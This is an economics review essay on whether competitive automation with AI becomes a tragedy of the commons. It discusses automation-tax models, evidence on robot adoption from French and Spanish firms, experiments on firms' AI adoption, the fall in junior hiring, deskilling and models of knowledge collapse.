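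As on Hardin's pasture, the corrective tax equals the harm a firm does to the others. Each automated task destroys 0.35 in sales, of which the firm itself loses 0.035, so the tax is the remaining 0.315. The general formula is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). If AI produces more per task than people do, the tax has to be higher to cancel the incentive to take sales from rivals.

Whether firms would benefit from such a tax depends on who gets the revenue. If the government returns it to them in equal lump sums, each firm gains the full 0.061. If the government keeps it, each firm ends up at −0.049, compared with 0.012 without the tax. If the government gives it to workers, who spend half of it in the market, workers' income rises from 53% to 87% of its original level, but each firm earns about 0.006, slightly less than without the tax. Workers and owners therefore both gain only if firms get enough of the tax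 back.

The tax would also be awkward to collect. Unlike rival firms, tax authorities can demand payroll and purchasing records, but they would still have to decide what counts as one automated task. A firm that never hired anyone has no record of replaced workers. If only one country imposed the tax, some automation could move abroad, so Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or border charges like those proposed for carbon.

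Some alternatives come closer to the tax than the table suggests. *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All* (Santens, 2026) accepts the case for an automation tax but disagrees with the paper about basic income, which Santens has long advocated. It would exempt firms that shared the gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers. The payments would work well in the example. If the law required firms to pay displaced workers about 0.33 for each task automated, automation would fall to 35%, and the money would go directly to those who had lost the work. Falk and Tsoukalas discuss severance pay mainly as something workers might bargain for, and conclude that it narrows the gap without closing it. They measure that gap from a joint optimum that also falls as severance rises, because firms count the payments as a cost.

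The paper's wording has become slightly more cautious. The abstract of the March version ends its list of failed remedies with "Only a Pigouvian automation tax can", but the version Ganz quoted in August drops the "only". The change fits the mathematics better, although both versions still list retraining and bargaining among the remedies that fail. Retraining closes the gap if workers recover their full wages, and so does an enforceable agreement that includes every firm. The model shows that these conditions are demanding, but not that they are impossible to meet.

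Even a government that acted for business owners as a group might not limit automation. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a different shared resource, social peace. Each firm's automation makes society more unequal and a revolt slightly more likely, so owners would jointly prefer less automation than they choose separately. The state can limit automation, redistribute income or repress the workers. Unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or the economy has very little capital, a state that represents owners prefers repression, which allows still more automation.

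### Whether the lost income comes back

The gap exists only if some of the displaced workers' spending does not return to the firms that lost it. It could return through new jobs, owners' spending, lower wages, other industries, lower prices or lower interest rates.

New jobs are the most familiar way for displaced workers to recover lost income. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) distinguish a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks, from a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks create work for people. They attribute slower US employment growth over the preceding three decades partly to stronger displacement, especially in manufacturing, and partly to weaker reinstatement. This supports Falk and Tsoukalas's assumption that workers recover less than they lose, at least for that period.

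Falk and Tsoukalas cite research in which laid-off workers suffered large, lasting losses of earnings. This is weaker support than it looks, because their *η* has to measure income across the whole workforce, including income from new jobs, whoever gets them. A laid-off call-centre worker may never earn as much again, while a younger person takes a newly created, well-paid job. Research on laid-off workers would count the first person's loss but not the second person's gain.

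The harm also depends on how fast automation displaces workers. RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* puts the likely displacement at 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, or at most about 1% of hours a year. An economy is much more likely to absorb that loss over 15 years than over two or three. But wages also support people who never buy from these firms. Taxes on labour provide about two-thirds of US federal revenue, and RAND estimates that displacing even 10% of high earners would cause a fiscal shock comparable to a recession. Falk and Tsoukalas leave out this loss of tax revenue, and a firm deciding whether to automate has just as little reason to count it.

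Evidence that firms are already replacing workers on a large scale is mixed. The management professor Peter Cappelli told Fortune (2026) that companies blaming AI for layoffs often say only that they expect it to cover the work, and that they say so because investors like to hear it. Payroll data show a clearer change among young workers. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that their employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, such as customer service, while employment of older workers in the same occupations has held steady or grown. Young workers usually earn less than experienced ones, so for now the loss to customers' income is probably smaller than the number of missing jobs suggests, and the effect on young workers' training may matter more than the lost income.

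Who loses work also affects the size of the loss in other ways. According to Chen, the top fifth of US earners account for between 47 and 65% of consumer spending, and many of them do the office work that AI is best at. Replacing a lawyer removes far more spending than replacing a cashier. But lawyers tend to have savings, so they may not cut back as quickly.

Owners' spending could make up for the lost demand if they bought the same things as the workers they replaced. But if they spent half their profits in the same market, automation in the example would fall only from 66.5% to 63.6%, because each firm would still share the benefit with nine others. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that wealthy owners spend much less than half their profits on everyday goods and put additional income into luxuries or investments. This seems right for a supermarket, but less so for an airline or a builder.

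Falling wages would make automation less attractive. If the wage dropped from 1 to 0.8, firms would automate 47% of their tasks, while the joint optimum would be 22%. The gap would close only if the wage fell to 0.3, the price of AI. No firm would automate at that wage, but every worker would have taken a 70% pay cut.

The general-equilibrium objection, which concerns effects on the rest of the economy, is much more serious. Money that a supermarket's customers no longer spend becomes somebody's profit, and that person may spend it on a yacht or a data centre, whose builders then earn more. Falk and Tsoukalas answer that a supermarket cannot easily start selling yachts. That explains why supermarkets would suffer, but it does not show that firms as a whole would. If yacht builders gain what supermarkets lose, automation has moved income from one industry to another, and there is no common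 loss for a tax to correct.

Lower prices create a similar difficulty. In the basic model, firms produce and sell the same quantity however much they automate, so the price falls when customers have less money. Suppose again that buyers with other sources of income spend 1 per task. As automation rises from 35% to 66.5%, the price falls by 8% and workers' income falls by 29%, so workers can buy about 23% less. But the other buyers, such as pensioners, get nearly 9% more for their money. The claim that everyone loses therefore covers only the workers and the owners. Falk and Tsoukalas measure welfare in money and acknowledge that this understates what consumers gain when more productive AI lowers prices. The calculation about working hours in *The Tragedy of Productivity* had the same weakness.

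The deepest version of the objection is based on owners saving more of their income than workers do. When automation shifts income towards owners, savings grow and interest rates fall until businesses and households borrow and spend enough to replace the lost sales. If this works smoothly, firms harm one another only through prices, and standard economic theory gives no reason to tax that harm. Falk and Tsoukalas accept this. They defend the tax only when interest rates are already too close to zero to fall far enough, or when displaced workers cannot borrow against their future earnings.

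Interest rates in the United States were near zero from the end of 2008 to 2015 and again in 2020 and 2021. A tax whose justification depends on near-zero rates would therefore be justified in some years and not in others.

Displaced workers' difficulty in borrowing lasts longer, but it does not determine whether automation goes too far. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which prices adjust freely and households cannot insure themselves against losing the value of their skills. Automation lowers consumption in the long run if it mostly replaces low-skilled work, makes it harder to move into skilled work, makes existing equipment obsolete and benefits only a few owners. It raises consumption if productivity grows strongly and ownership is broad. Changing only the assumption about skills, so that AI helps people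 move into skilled work, also raises consumption substantially.

A rough comparison with US data places the current economy near the boundary between the two outcomes. Bayraktar does not claim that either outcome is inefficient, since showing that would require working out separately what a planner could achieve. The result still weakens the case for a general automation tax, because the same inability to insure or borrow can accompany a large gain or a large loss, depending on facts that nobody has measured well.

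Falk and Tsoukalas propose an observable test. Cost-cutting technology normally raises profits, so their explanation would become much more likely if profits fell across an industry while its firms laid off large numbers of people. They suggest looking at customer support, software services and banks' back offices, but accept that displacement has not yet been large enough for the effect to show. Even such a fall would not answer the objection about yachts, because the spending might have gone to another industry, so the test also needs figures for the whole economy.

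### Excess automation without dependence

The model shows how firms can automate more than is good for them, but it does not by itself show that society comes to depend on automation. It has only one period, and human workers are still available afterwards, at the old wage and just as capable. Customers' income also recovers as soon as firms rehire, whereas an overgrazed pasture takes years to grow back. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that investments in automation are largely irreversible, but the equations that produce the excess automation don't include irreversibility.

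In practice, some firms rehire after replacing workers with AI. The research company Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI, and it expects them to reverse about half of those layoffs, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026). Many of the new jobs will be abroad or at lower pay, so the original workers may not get their income back even if people do the work again. But employers who can rehire are not yet strongly dependent on the software.

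A small addition to the example shows how excess automation could become hard to undo. Suppose integrating AI is a one-off expense, and the government introduces its tax only after the firms have automated 66.5% of their tasks. With integration already paid for, each automated task saves a firm 0.7 and costs it 0.035 in lost sales. A tax of 0.315 would have stopped the firms at 35% if introduced earlier, but now it would bring back no jobs. To do that, the tax would have to exceed 0.665 plus the cost of hiring and training people.

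The firms would not want to reverse the automation even if they all did so together, because each task returned to a worker would cost them 0.7 in savings and restore only 0.35 in sales. They would regret having spent so much on integration, but they would still profit more by keeping the machines running. Workers would gain from a reversal, since each returned task would restore 0.7 of their income. This lock-in could turn into dependence if the people who used to do the work lost their skills or retired without successors.

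## Robots in French factories: what a rival's automation does to other firms

Critch's story and Falk and Tsoukalas's model both rely on competition to push firms towards automation. When one firm automates, its rivals might carry on as before, lose customers and shrink, or they might automate too because competition forces them to. The claim that firms "have to follow" requires the second response. Economists have mostly studied how rivals respond to industrial robots, using records that go back to 1990, and have only recently begun to study how they respond to AI.

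### Adopters and their competitors in France

In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. They combined a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files to identify which had bought robots. The 598 buyers they found made up about 1% of the firms but 20% of manufacturing employment. Twelve of the 21 largest firms bought robots, compared with 37 of the 34,280 firms with ten workers or fewer.

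The customs records miss many firms that imported three or fewer robots from elsewhere in the European Union, and a firm that bought all its robots before 2010 counts as a non-adopter. The comparison group therefore includes some robot users, which probably makes adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they were.

Over the five years, the adopters' value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) grew about 20% more than that of similar firms in the same industry and area. Their total hours worked grew about 11% more, even though labour's share of value added fell by 4.3 percentage points. Giving bigger employers more weight roughly halves both gains.

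Firms that competed with robot adopters did worse. Acemoglu and colleagues compared firms in the same main industry that sold different mixes of products and so faced different amounts of competition from robot users. Where adopters' share of a firm's markets was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's employment fell by 2.5% and its value added by 2.1%, though the estimate for value added is too imprecise to rule out no loss.

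Together, these estimates imply that robots reduced industry employment by 3.2%. In an industry with 1,000 workers, 200 of them at adopting firms, robots would add about 7 jobs at those firms, while competition from them would remove about 39 across the industry.

Rivals lose more jobs than adopters create because adopters need fewer workers for the same output. Suppose two firms each make 100 units with 100 workers. One installs robots, which reduce the labor it needs to 0.7 workers per unit, then cuts its price and takes half its rival's customers. It now makes 150 units with 105 workers, five more than before, while its rival makes 50 units with 50 workers. Total employment has fallen from 200 to 155, although total output is the same. Lower prices might also attract new customers, but the adopter would have to raise the two firms' total sales by about 32% to restore the lost jobs.

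The 3.2% figure is uncertain. When Acemoglu and colleagues controlled for broader industry groups, the loss came to about 1.2%, and none of their estimates count jobs that cheaper goods may create in other industries. The same arithmetic applied to value added implies a fall of about 1.7% for the whole industry, which is odd if customers merely moved to cheaper producers. Lower prices may explain part of the fall, but the result is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

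### A longer record from Spain

Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020), in *Robots and Firms*, found a similar pattern in an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms reported every four years whether they used robots. The main analysis covers 4,446 firms that had no robots when they joined the survey; 644 of these firms later adopted them. Koch and colleagues compared each firm with its own past, and reweighted the sample so that adopters and non-adopters had similar sales, growth, productivity and exports.

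Output at firms that adopted robots rose by almost 25% within four years, or possibly seven, given the gaps between the questions. Their employment rose by about 10%. When robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half, non-adopters in that industry lost about 10% of their jobs, and their output fell by slightly more.

### Losing business without following

Both studies provide evidence that business moved to adopters, but neither tests whether a rival's robots led a firm to buy its own. Many firms didn't buy any, and almost 80% of Spanish manufacturers still had no robots in 2014, although about 60% of the large ones had them. Koch and colleagues found only weak evidence that non-adopters were more likely to close. These firms lost sales and jobs by not automating, but many of them survived without robots for decades.

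A rival's robots can make automating less attractive to a firm. In the model that Koch and colleagues use, robots have a fixed cost, so only firms with enough sales gain from installing them. Suppose a robot line costs 100 a year and saves 1 on each unit. A firm that sells 120 units a year would gain 20 by installing it. If a rival automates first and takes a quarter of the firm's customers, the firm sells only 90 units and would lose 10. Automating is then not a dominant strategy, because it is profitable only if the rival has not already done it.

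An industry can still become highly automated this way, because the automated firms grow while the others shrink. By 2014, firms with robots made up just over 20% of the firms in the Spanish survey but employed more than 40% of the workers. This shift could reduce an industry's fallback capacity, since the shrinking firms are the ones that still know how to work without robots.

On the other hand, 247 of the 644 Spanish firms that adopted robots later reported that they no longer used them, including 70 that went back and forth. Smaller firms were more likely to stop. Some of these reversals may be mistaken answers to a yes-or-no question, but if even half of them are real, the reversal cost was often low enough for a single factory to bear.

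It is also unclear whether the firms as a group would have been better off with fewer robots. Some of the sales that non-adopters lose go to adopters, and customers benefit if prices fall. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that French exporters with robots cut their export prices by 1 to 6% relative to other exporters, though the lower figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither study adds up the gains and losses of firms, workers and customers, so neither can establish a tragedy of the commons.

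### Better firms adopt first

In Spain, firms that adopted robots were already larger and more productive than those that didn't, and a firm whose output was one standard deviation higher was 7 percentage points more likely to adopt later. A well-run firm might buy robots and also design better products, in which case its rivals would lose customers even if the robots had no effect on them.

Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that firms with more potential to grow may be more likely to buy robots. In their working paper they nevertheless call the overall effect on employment an "impact", but in the published abstract they call it an "association", which suits the evidence better.

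Koch and colleagues deal with the problem more thoroughly in their Spanish study. They checked whether firms that would adopt robots four years later were already pulling ahead. In the reweighted sample, the estimated lead was about 7%, compared with a gain of about 12% in the period of adoption. They take reassurance from the fact that the lead is not statistically different from zero. But it is large enough that some of the apparent benefit of robots may have come from growth already under way.

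### Whether firms follow their rivals into AI

Researchers can't easily make randomly chosen firms automate, so *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) tested how firms respond to information about their competitors. It studied about 3,000 Italian firms in a Bank of Italy survey. On average, they underestimated the share of similar firms that had adopted advanced technologies by about 25 percentage points. A randomly chosen half were then told the share found in an earlier survey. Of these firms, 44.3% planned to use robots by 2027, compared with 37.6% of the others.

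When the share of competitors that a firm expected to adopt robots rose by 1 percentage point, the firm's own probability of planning to use them rose by 0.704 points. If every firm reacted this strongly and knew what the others were doing, an initial rise of 1 point would eventually grow to 1/(1 − 0.704), or about 3.4 points. In the basic model in *The AI Laoyff Trap*, by contrast, how much a firm automates doesn't depend on what its rivals do. But the estimate is about plans, and mainly reflects firms whose beliefs the information changed.

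Plans to use AI did not change measurably in Italy, though the experiment could have missed a modest effect. In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) did find one in a larger European experiment. They told half of 3,316 firms in twelve countries how many similar firms had invested in AI. The informed firms planned to devote 10.1% of their investment to AI over the next year, compared with 8.3% for the rest. When a firm expected the share of domestic competitors investing in AI to be 1 percentage point higher, it raised its own planned AI share of investment by 0.57 points.

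Expecting more foreign competitors to invest had no significant effect. This bears on Critch's version 1c, in which countries with loose rules undermine strict ones. If firms respond mostly to domestic rivals, a national limit on automation might hold for longer than version 1c suggests, at least in businesses that sell locally. Such a limit would do less to protect an exporter whose foreign rivals had cut their costs.

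A firm may copy its rivals because it fears losing customers to them, or because it takes their choice as a sign that the technology works. Only the first motive fits the idea that firms are forced to automate. Baumann and colleagues found some support for it, since the response to domestic rivals was about twice as strong in less concentrated markets as in more concentrated ones, but they warn that the comparison is statistically weak. In Italy, the response for robots was, if anything, stronger in concentrated markets, where competitive pressure should be lower.

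German evidence also suggests that firms learn from one another. Menkhoff, in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, gave firms information about AI's productivity gains and its use in their industry. Firms that did not yet use AI became more optimistic about their business when they heard that competitors had adopted it, which suggests they did not see it mainly as a threat. Firms that already used AI cut their prices, which is a more familiar response to competition and benefits customers. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who received the information had enough authority to act on it. The experiment therefore changed behaviour as well as plans, but some of that change may be due to the information about productivity gains rather than about competitors.

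Many firms plan to adopt AI without believing that their rivals are ahead. In the Italian group that received no information, about half the firms planned to use AI by 2027, yet on average they expected only 19% of their competitors to be using advanced technologies by then. Most of those plans are easier to explain if firms see adoption as a dominant strategy than if they fear falling behind.

The reasons managers give are consistent with this. When Baumann and colleagues asked AI users for their two main reasons for using it, 28% of answers were improving core processes, 25% improving other processes, 14% supporting research and innovation, and 12% cutting staff costs. These answers don't rule out competitive pressure, since managers chose from a fixed list and may want better processes because a competitor has them.

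Other research finds that adoption depends on what a firm can already do. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) reviews evidence that French firms were more likely to adopt AI if they already had data security systems and trained their staff in computing. In Denmark, workforce education predicted which kind of AI a firm used. A firm without these advantages may feel pressure from its rivals to adopt AI but be unable to do so.

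Automation can also spread through business partners. *Technology Spillovers, Diffusion and Rivalry in Firm Networks* (Bilgin, Faia and Ottaviano, 2024) used Turkish data on robots and found that firms connected to an adopter became more productive and more likely to adopt robots themselves. Firms whose competitors adopted robots tended to have short-run losses. This gives some support to the part of Critch's story in which automation spreads between trading partners, although the Turkish firms benefited from their partners' robots even when they did not buy any.

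### Whether AI adopters gain market share

Evidence that firms using AI take customers from other firms is still mostly indirect, and it has the same selection problem as the robot studies. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that listed companies with higher revenue per employee were somewhat more likely to later adopt OpenAI's business product. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that firms using AI have higher stock-market values relative to their assets, but that most of the difference disappears after controls for lasting differences between firms. The paper interprets this as a sign that highly valued firms are more likely to adopt AI, rather than as a sign that AI raises their value.

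Early figures may also understate what adopters will eventually gain. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) summarises research by Kristina McElheran and colleagues on American industrial firms, whose productivity fell at first after they adopted AI and rose later. While its productivity is down, a firm has no cost advantage with which to win customers.

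Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expect it to raise productivity and output considerably and to reduce employment modestly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms using AI in more parts of the business performed better, but only 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of it. If only some firms achieve the gains the executives expect, their rivals could begin to lose business as the French and Spanish manufacturers did.

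## Training the next generation of experts when AI does the junior work

The French and Spanish manufacturers that lost business to robot users still employed people who could work without robots. In law, medicine or software, AI could cut off the supply of people who can work without it, because beginners in those professions learn by doing routine work that AI now does well. A firm that stops hiring beginners can hope to recruit experts later only if other firms keep training them.

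### Why a firm trains people who may leave

The economist Gary Becker (1962) distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at any employer, from firm-specific training, such as learning one company's own systems. The firm and the worker share the cost of firm-specific training because the skill is of no use elsewhere. A worker with general training can leave for any employer that pays the full value of that training, so Becker concluded that trainees would pay for it themselves by accepting low wages while they learned.

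Employers often keep part of the gain from a worker's skill, which gives them a reason to train people but also gives rivals a reason to poach those workers. If wages fully reflected the cost of training and the value of the skill, the person who paid for the training would also collect the return, and skill would not be a commons.

Suppose a firm spends 60 on a junior's pay and supervision, and the junior's work during training is worth 50. Once trained, the junior produces an extra 100, half of which goes to them in higher pay and half to whoever employs them. If half of all trainees leave, the firm can expect to get back 25 for a net cost of 10, so it trains them. If AI then takes over some of the routine work and the junior's contribution falls to 30, the net cost rises to 30, and training no longer pays because the firm still expects to get back only 25.

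The table gives one firm's gain or loss after that change, if the trainees who leave spread evenly across the other firms.

| | Other firms train | Other firms stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm trains** | 20 | −5 |
| **Firm stops** | 25 | 0 |

Stopping is a dominant strategy because it leaves the firm 5 better off in either column. But if all the firms stop, each gives up a gain of 20, and the would-be trainees lose their higher pay.

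The trainee could make training worthwhile for the firm by accepting a little over 5 less in pay now in return for 50 later. Many trainees could not afford this, and minimum wages or fixed salary bands may rule it out. The example also depends on experts staying valuable. If AI improved until a trained person added only 25 instead of 100, training would cost more than its total benefit to everyone, and firms would be right to stop.

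*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) applies Hardin's argument to whole professions. When a profession loses a future expert, the loss falls on every organisation that might have hired or relied on that person. Some of these organisations need experts to check the output of the AI systems that replaced the juniors. The problem arises only where AI does the tasks beginners learn from and formal education cannot replace that experience. Lovett therefore expects it to be less of a problem in nursing and the building trades, where people learn mostly through physical practice.

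Depletion would also be hard to notice. Overfishing soon leads to smaller catches, but a profession's existing experts can keep working well for years after recruitment stops. Lovett presents the depletion of whole professions as a prediction, not as something already observed.

### Fewer young people hired

The newest payroll data show the size of the fall in young workers' employment that SIEPR reported. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a 15% gap in July 2025.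 Experienced workers again show no comparable gap.

Employment of young people in exposed occupations has fallen because of less hiring, since they have not been leaving their jobs at a higher rate. The fall is concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them, and does not appear where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relation to AI exposure. These figures cover base pay and leave out bonuses, but there is little sign so far of the lower trainee wages that would keep Becker's arrangement going.

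Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole pattern. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for that reduces the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 to 9 percentage points. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic and then fell back, but they had returned to their earlier position by November 2022 and kept falling afterwards. In a national survey for 2024, the gap was only about 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, so some junior jobs may have moved to small companies outside the sample.

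Fewer junior posts do not yet mean a shortage of experts. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that adverts for entry-level jobs fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while adverts for senior jobs rose by 14.7%. But people with more than ten years' experience made up 30% of applicants for entry-level jobs, more than any other group, which suggests that employers are not yet short of experienced staff. Some firms also train juniors for their own benefit. IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure its future senior staff. For a company that large, which can offer long careers, ending junior training may not be a dominant strategy.

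### What AI does to the skills of people who use it

Skill can also decline among people who already have it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres that had begun to use AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those in the three months after, 1,443 in all. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

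The study was observational, and the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. Catrinescu adds that three months is too short to distinguish lost skill from a habit of relying on the machine, which doctors might drop after learning they had missed a growth. A lapse in attention might disappear within days, without the practice needed to restore a lost skill.

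Beginners who rely on AI may never learn the skills that experts need. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin studied programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that those who relied on AI gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code unaided. This matters for training because debugging is much of what a senior programmer does when AI-written code fails.

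A larger experiment suggests that AI's effect on learning depends largely on how the tool is designed. Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school students to practise mathematics with unrestricted AI, with a version of the same AI that withheld solutions, or without AI. Unrestricted access raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores in a later unaided exam by 17%. The restricted version raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores. It is still unknown whether the same restriction would work for a junior lawyer, who may wait years to learn whether a judgement was right.

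These studies measure what happens to individuals. They would support a commons only if one person's lost skill made other people worse off.

### The knowledge-collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models one way this could happen. A doctor who works hard on a difficult case learns about that patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows about the disease. The doctor considers only the patient when deciding how hard to work, because one doctor's contribution to medicine is negligible. Together, though, doctors' contributions keep medical knowledge up to date.

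In each period, people need both general knowledge and knowledge of their own case to decide well. AI gives them accurate advice about their case, so they make less effort and add less to general knowledge. In the basic model, this advice is worthless without the general knowledge to apply it, and AI adds no general knowledge of its own.

If *X* is the precision of general knowledge, *E* is what everyone's effort adds to it, and *Σ*² is how much the world changes from one period to the next, then

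1/*X*(next period) = 1/(*X* + *E*) + *Σ*².

Knowledge can collapse if, as the stock of knowledge *X* gets small, the effort people choose to make falls faster than the effort needed to keep *X* steady. The effort needed is proportional to the square of *X*, so halving *X* cuts it to a quarter. Halving *X* also lowers the reward for effort by about 29%, because understanding a case is less useful to someone who knows less about the subject. How far people's effort then falls depends on its elasticity, the percentage change in effort for a 1% change in reward.

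Knowledge recovers if the elasticity is below 4 and is gradually lost if it is above 4. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls to about 35% of its previous level, which is more than the quarter needed to maintain knowledge. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little.

Below 4, better AI still lowers the stock of general knowledge, but the stock settles above zero. Above 4, a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough of it, and otherwise loses it all. More accurate AI raises this tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses however much the society starts with. Better sharing of what people learn makes collapse less likely.

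An elasticity of 4 is high, meaning that a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third. Studies of individual workers usually find that hours respond to pay with an elasticity below 1, although people may give up the effort of learning more readily than paid work. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, note that the original paper does not estimate this number. They conclude that collapse is possible under certain conditions, whereas popular summaries called it mathematically guaranteed. They add that people may spend the effort they save on harder problems, which could add to general knowledge.

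The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is becoming hard to defend. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extension of their model where AI generates some knowledge without human effort, knowledge falls at worst to a low level, not to zero. Another objection is that the people in the model live for one period and are all alike. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that adding overlapping generations would change the stability results. In most professions, older members who learned without AI work alongside younger ones for decades, which would at least slow a collapse.

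The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. Catrinescu puts the monthly total at over 200,000 at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before ChatGPT, and Kallel and El Louadi warn that some of the reasoning once posted there may have moved to private chats and company wikis. But a solution in a private chat does not help the next programmer with the same problem, unless an AI company trains on it.

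### Why going back is harder than adopting

*The AI Layoff Trap* assumed that human workers would still be available, and just as capable, after firms automated. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, people work either unaided or with AI, and tend to copy colleagues who are doing better. The value of unaided work equals the person's current skill, from 0 for none to 1 for a full expert. Work with AI has a value of *b*, regardless of the person's skill. Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI.

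A group of experts takes up AI only if *b* is above 1, meaning that AI does better than they do. One might expect them to give it up again if *b* fell below 1. But once everyone has lost their skill, the first person to stop using AI earns almost nothing and may well go back to it before relearning much. Others follow only if such people's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, exceeds *b*. The threshold for returning is roughly

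*ρ*/(1 + *ρ*),

where *ρ* is twice the rate of relearning divided by the rate at which people reconsider how they work. In Lambiotte's standard case *ρ* is 0.4, which gives 0.29, or 0.32 by the exact calculation. An AI tool worth 0.6 would therefore never win over a group of experts, but a group that already relied on it would keep it.

How fast people lose their skills does not change either threshold, because someone with no skill left starts from zero however quickly they lost it. Doubling the speed of relearning does help, raising the threshold for returning from 0.32 to 0.49. Between the two thresholds, the speed of loss matters. For a tool worth 0.6, if skills fade slowly, a group whose skills have adjusted to its habits tips into full reliance once 71% of people use AI. If skills fade four times as fast, it tips at 48%.

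Who still has the skill also matters. Lambiotte simulated groups in which 70% of people used AI and average skill was 0.6. The whole group returned to unaided work when the people working unaided were mostly skilled, but everyone ended up relying on AI when AI users held most of the skill. Colleagues can see an unaided expert doing well and copy them, whereas an AI user's expertise goes unseen and fades. The same amount of skill had about three times as much influence on the outcome when a non-user held it.

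A temporary period of low prices can keep people using AI even after prices rise again. Lambiotte raised the value of AI from 0.6 to 1.2, as low prices might, and then returned it to 0.6. Groups stayed on AI if the higher value had lasted about 16 rounds of reconsidering, or roughly four months if people reconsider weekly.

The model probably overstates how hard it is to return to working without the tool. If an expert skill took about five years to relearn and people reconsidered weekly, the formula would put the threshold below 0.01, so a group would keep using a tool even if it were worth only a hundredth as much as an expert. This happens because people in the model compare only current earnings. Medical students accept years without earnings because a doctor's salary comes later, and employers can plan ahead in the same way.

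In Lambiotte's basic model, people stay trapped because they are short-sighted. Each person could relearn alone and eventually earn 1 instead of 0.6, whatever the others did, so the trap is not a tragedy of the commons. Relearning would become a collective problem if people needed experts to teach them and too few experts were left.

### Keeping people as a fallback

Employers can look further ahead than the people in Lambiotte's model, and some have a reason to preserve skill even when AI does the work better. In Singh and colleagues' June 2026 model, AI outperforms a worker when it functions, but it sometimes fails. The firm decides how much to involve the worker. More involvement lowers output today but leaves the worker better able to step in when AI fails.

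If workers cannot change jobs, the firm involves its least skilled people most, because they have the most to learn. If workers can leave, the firm faces Becker's problem, because another employer may benefit from the training. But mobile workers also prefer jobs that teach them something, and where pay is standardised a firm can compete for them by offering to build their skills. Mobility reduces firms' investment in skill if workers respond weakly to such offers, but need not do so if they respond strongly enough.

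This offers some hope for the shared pool of expertise, but less for beginners. Competition for staff shifts training towards people whose skill is already close to AI's level, because they gain the most on the job market from extra skill. One firm can also end up training people while an identical firm recruits from the shared pool.

More reliable AI makes human skill less necessary as a fallback, but it also gives people fewer chances to practise, so building that skill takes more deliberate investment. Investment in skill can therefore be highest when AI is moderately reliable.

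### Whether the loss falls on the firm that causes it

Catrinescu presents an argument, credited to the researcher Takuma Kimura, that much of the lost capability may not be a shared loss. When many firms lay people off at once, the crowded job market hurts every displaced worker, whichever firm let them go. But when a firm's use of AI erodes its own employees' skills, the firm itself is left with a less capable workforce. The displaced workers' lost spending still hurts other firms, as *The AI Layoff Trap* describes.

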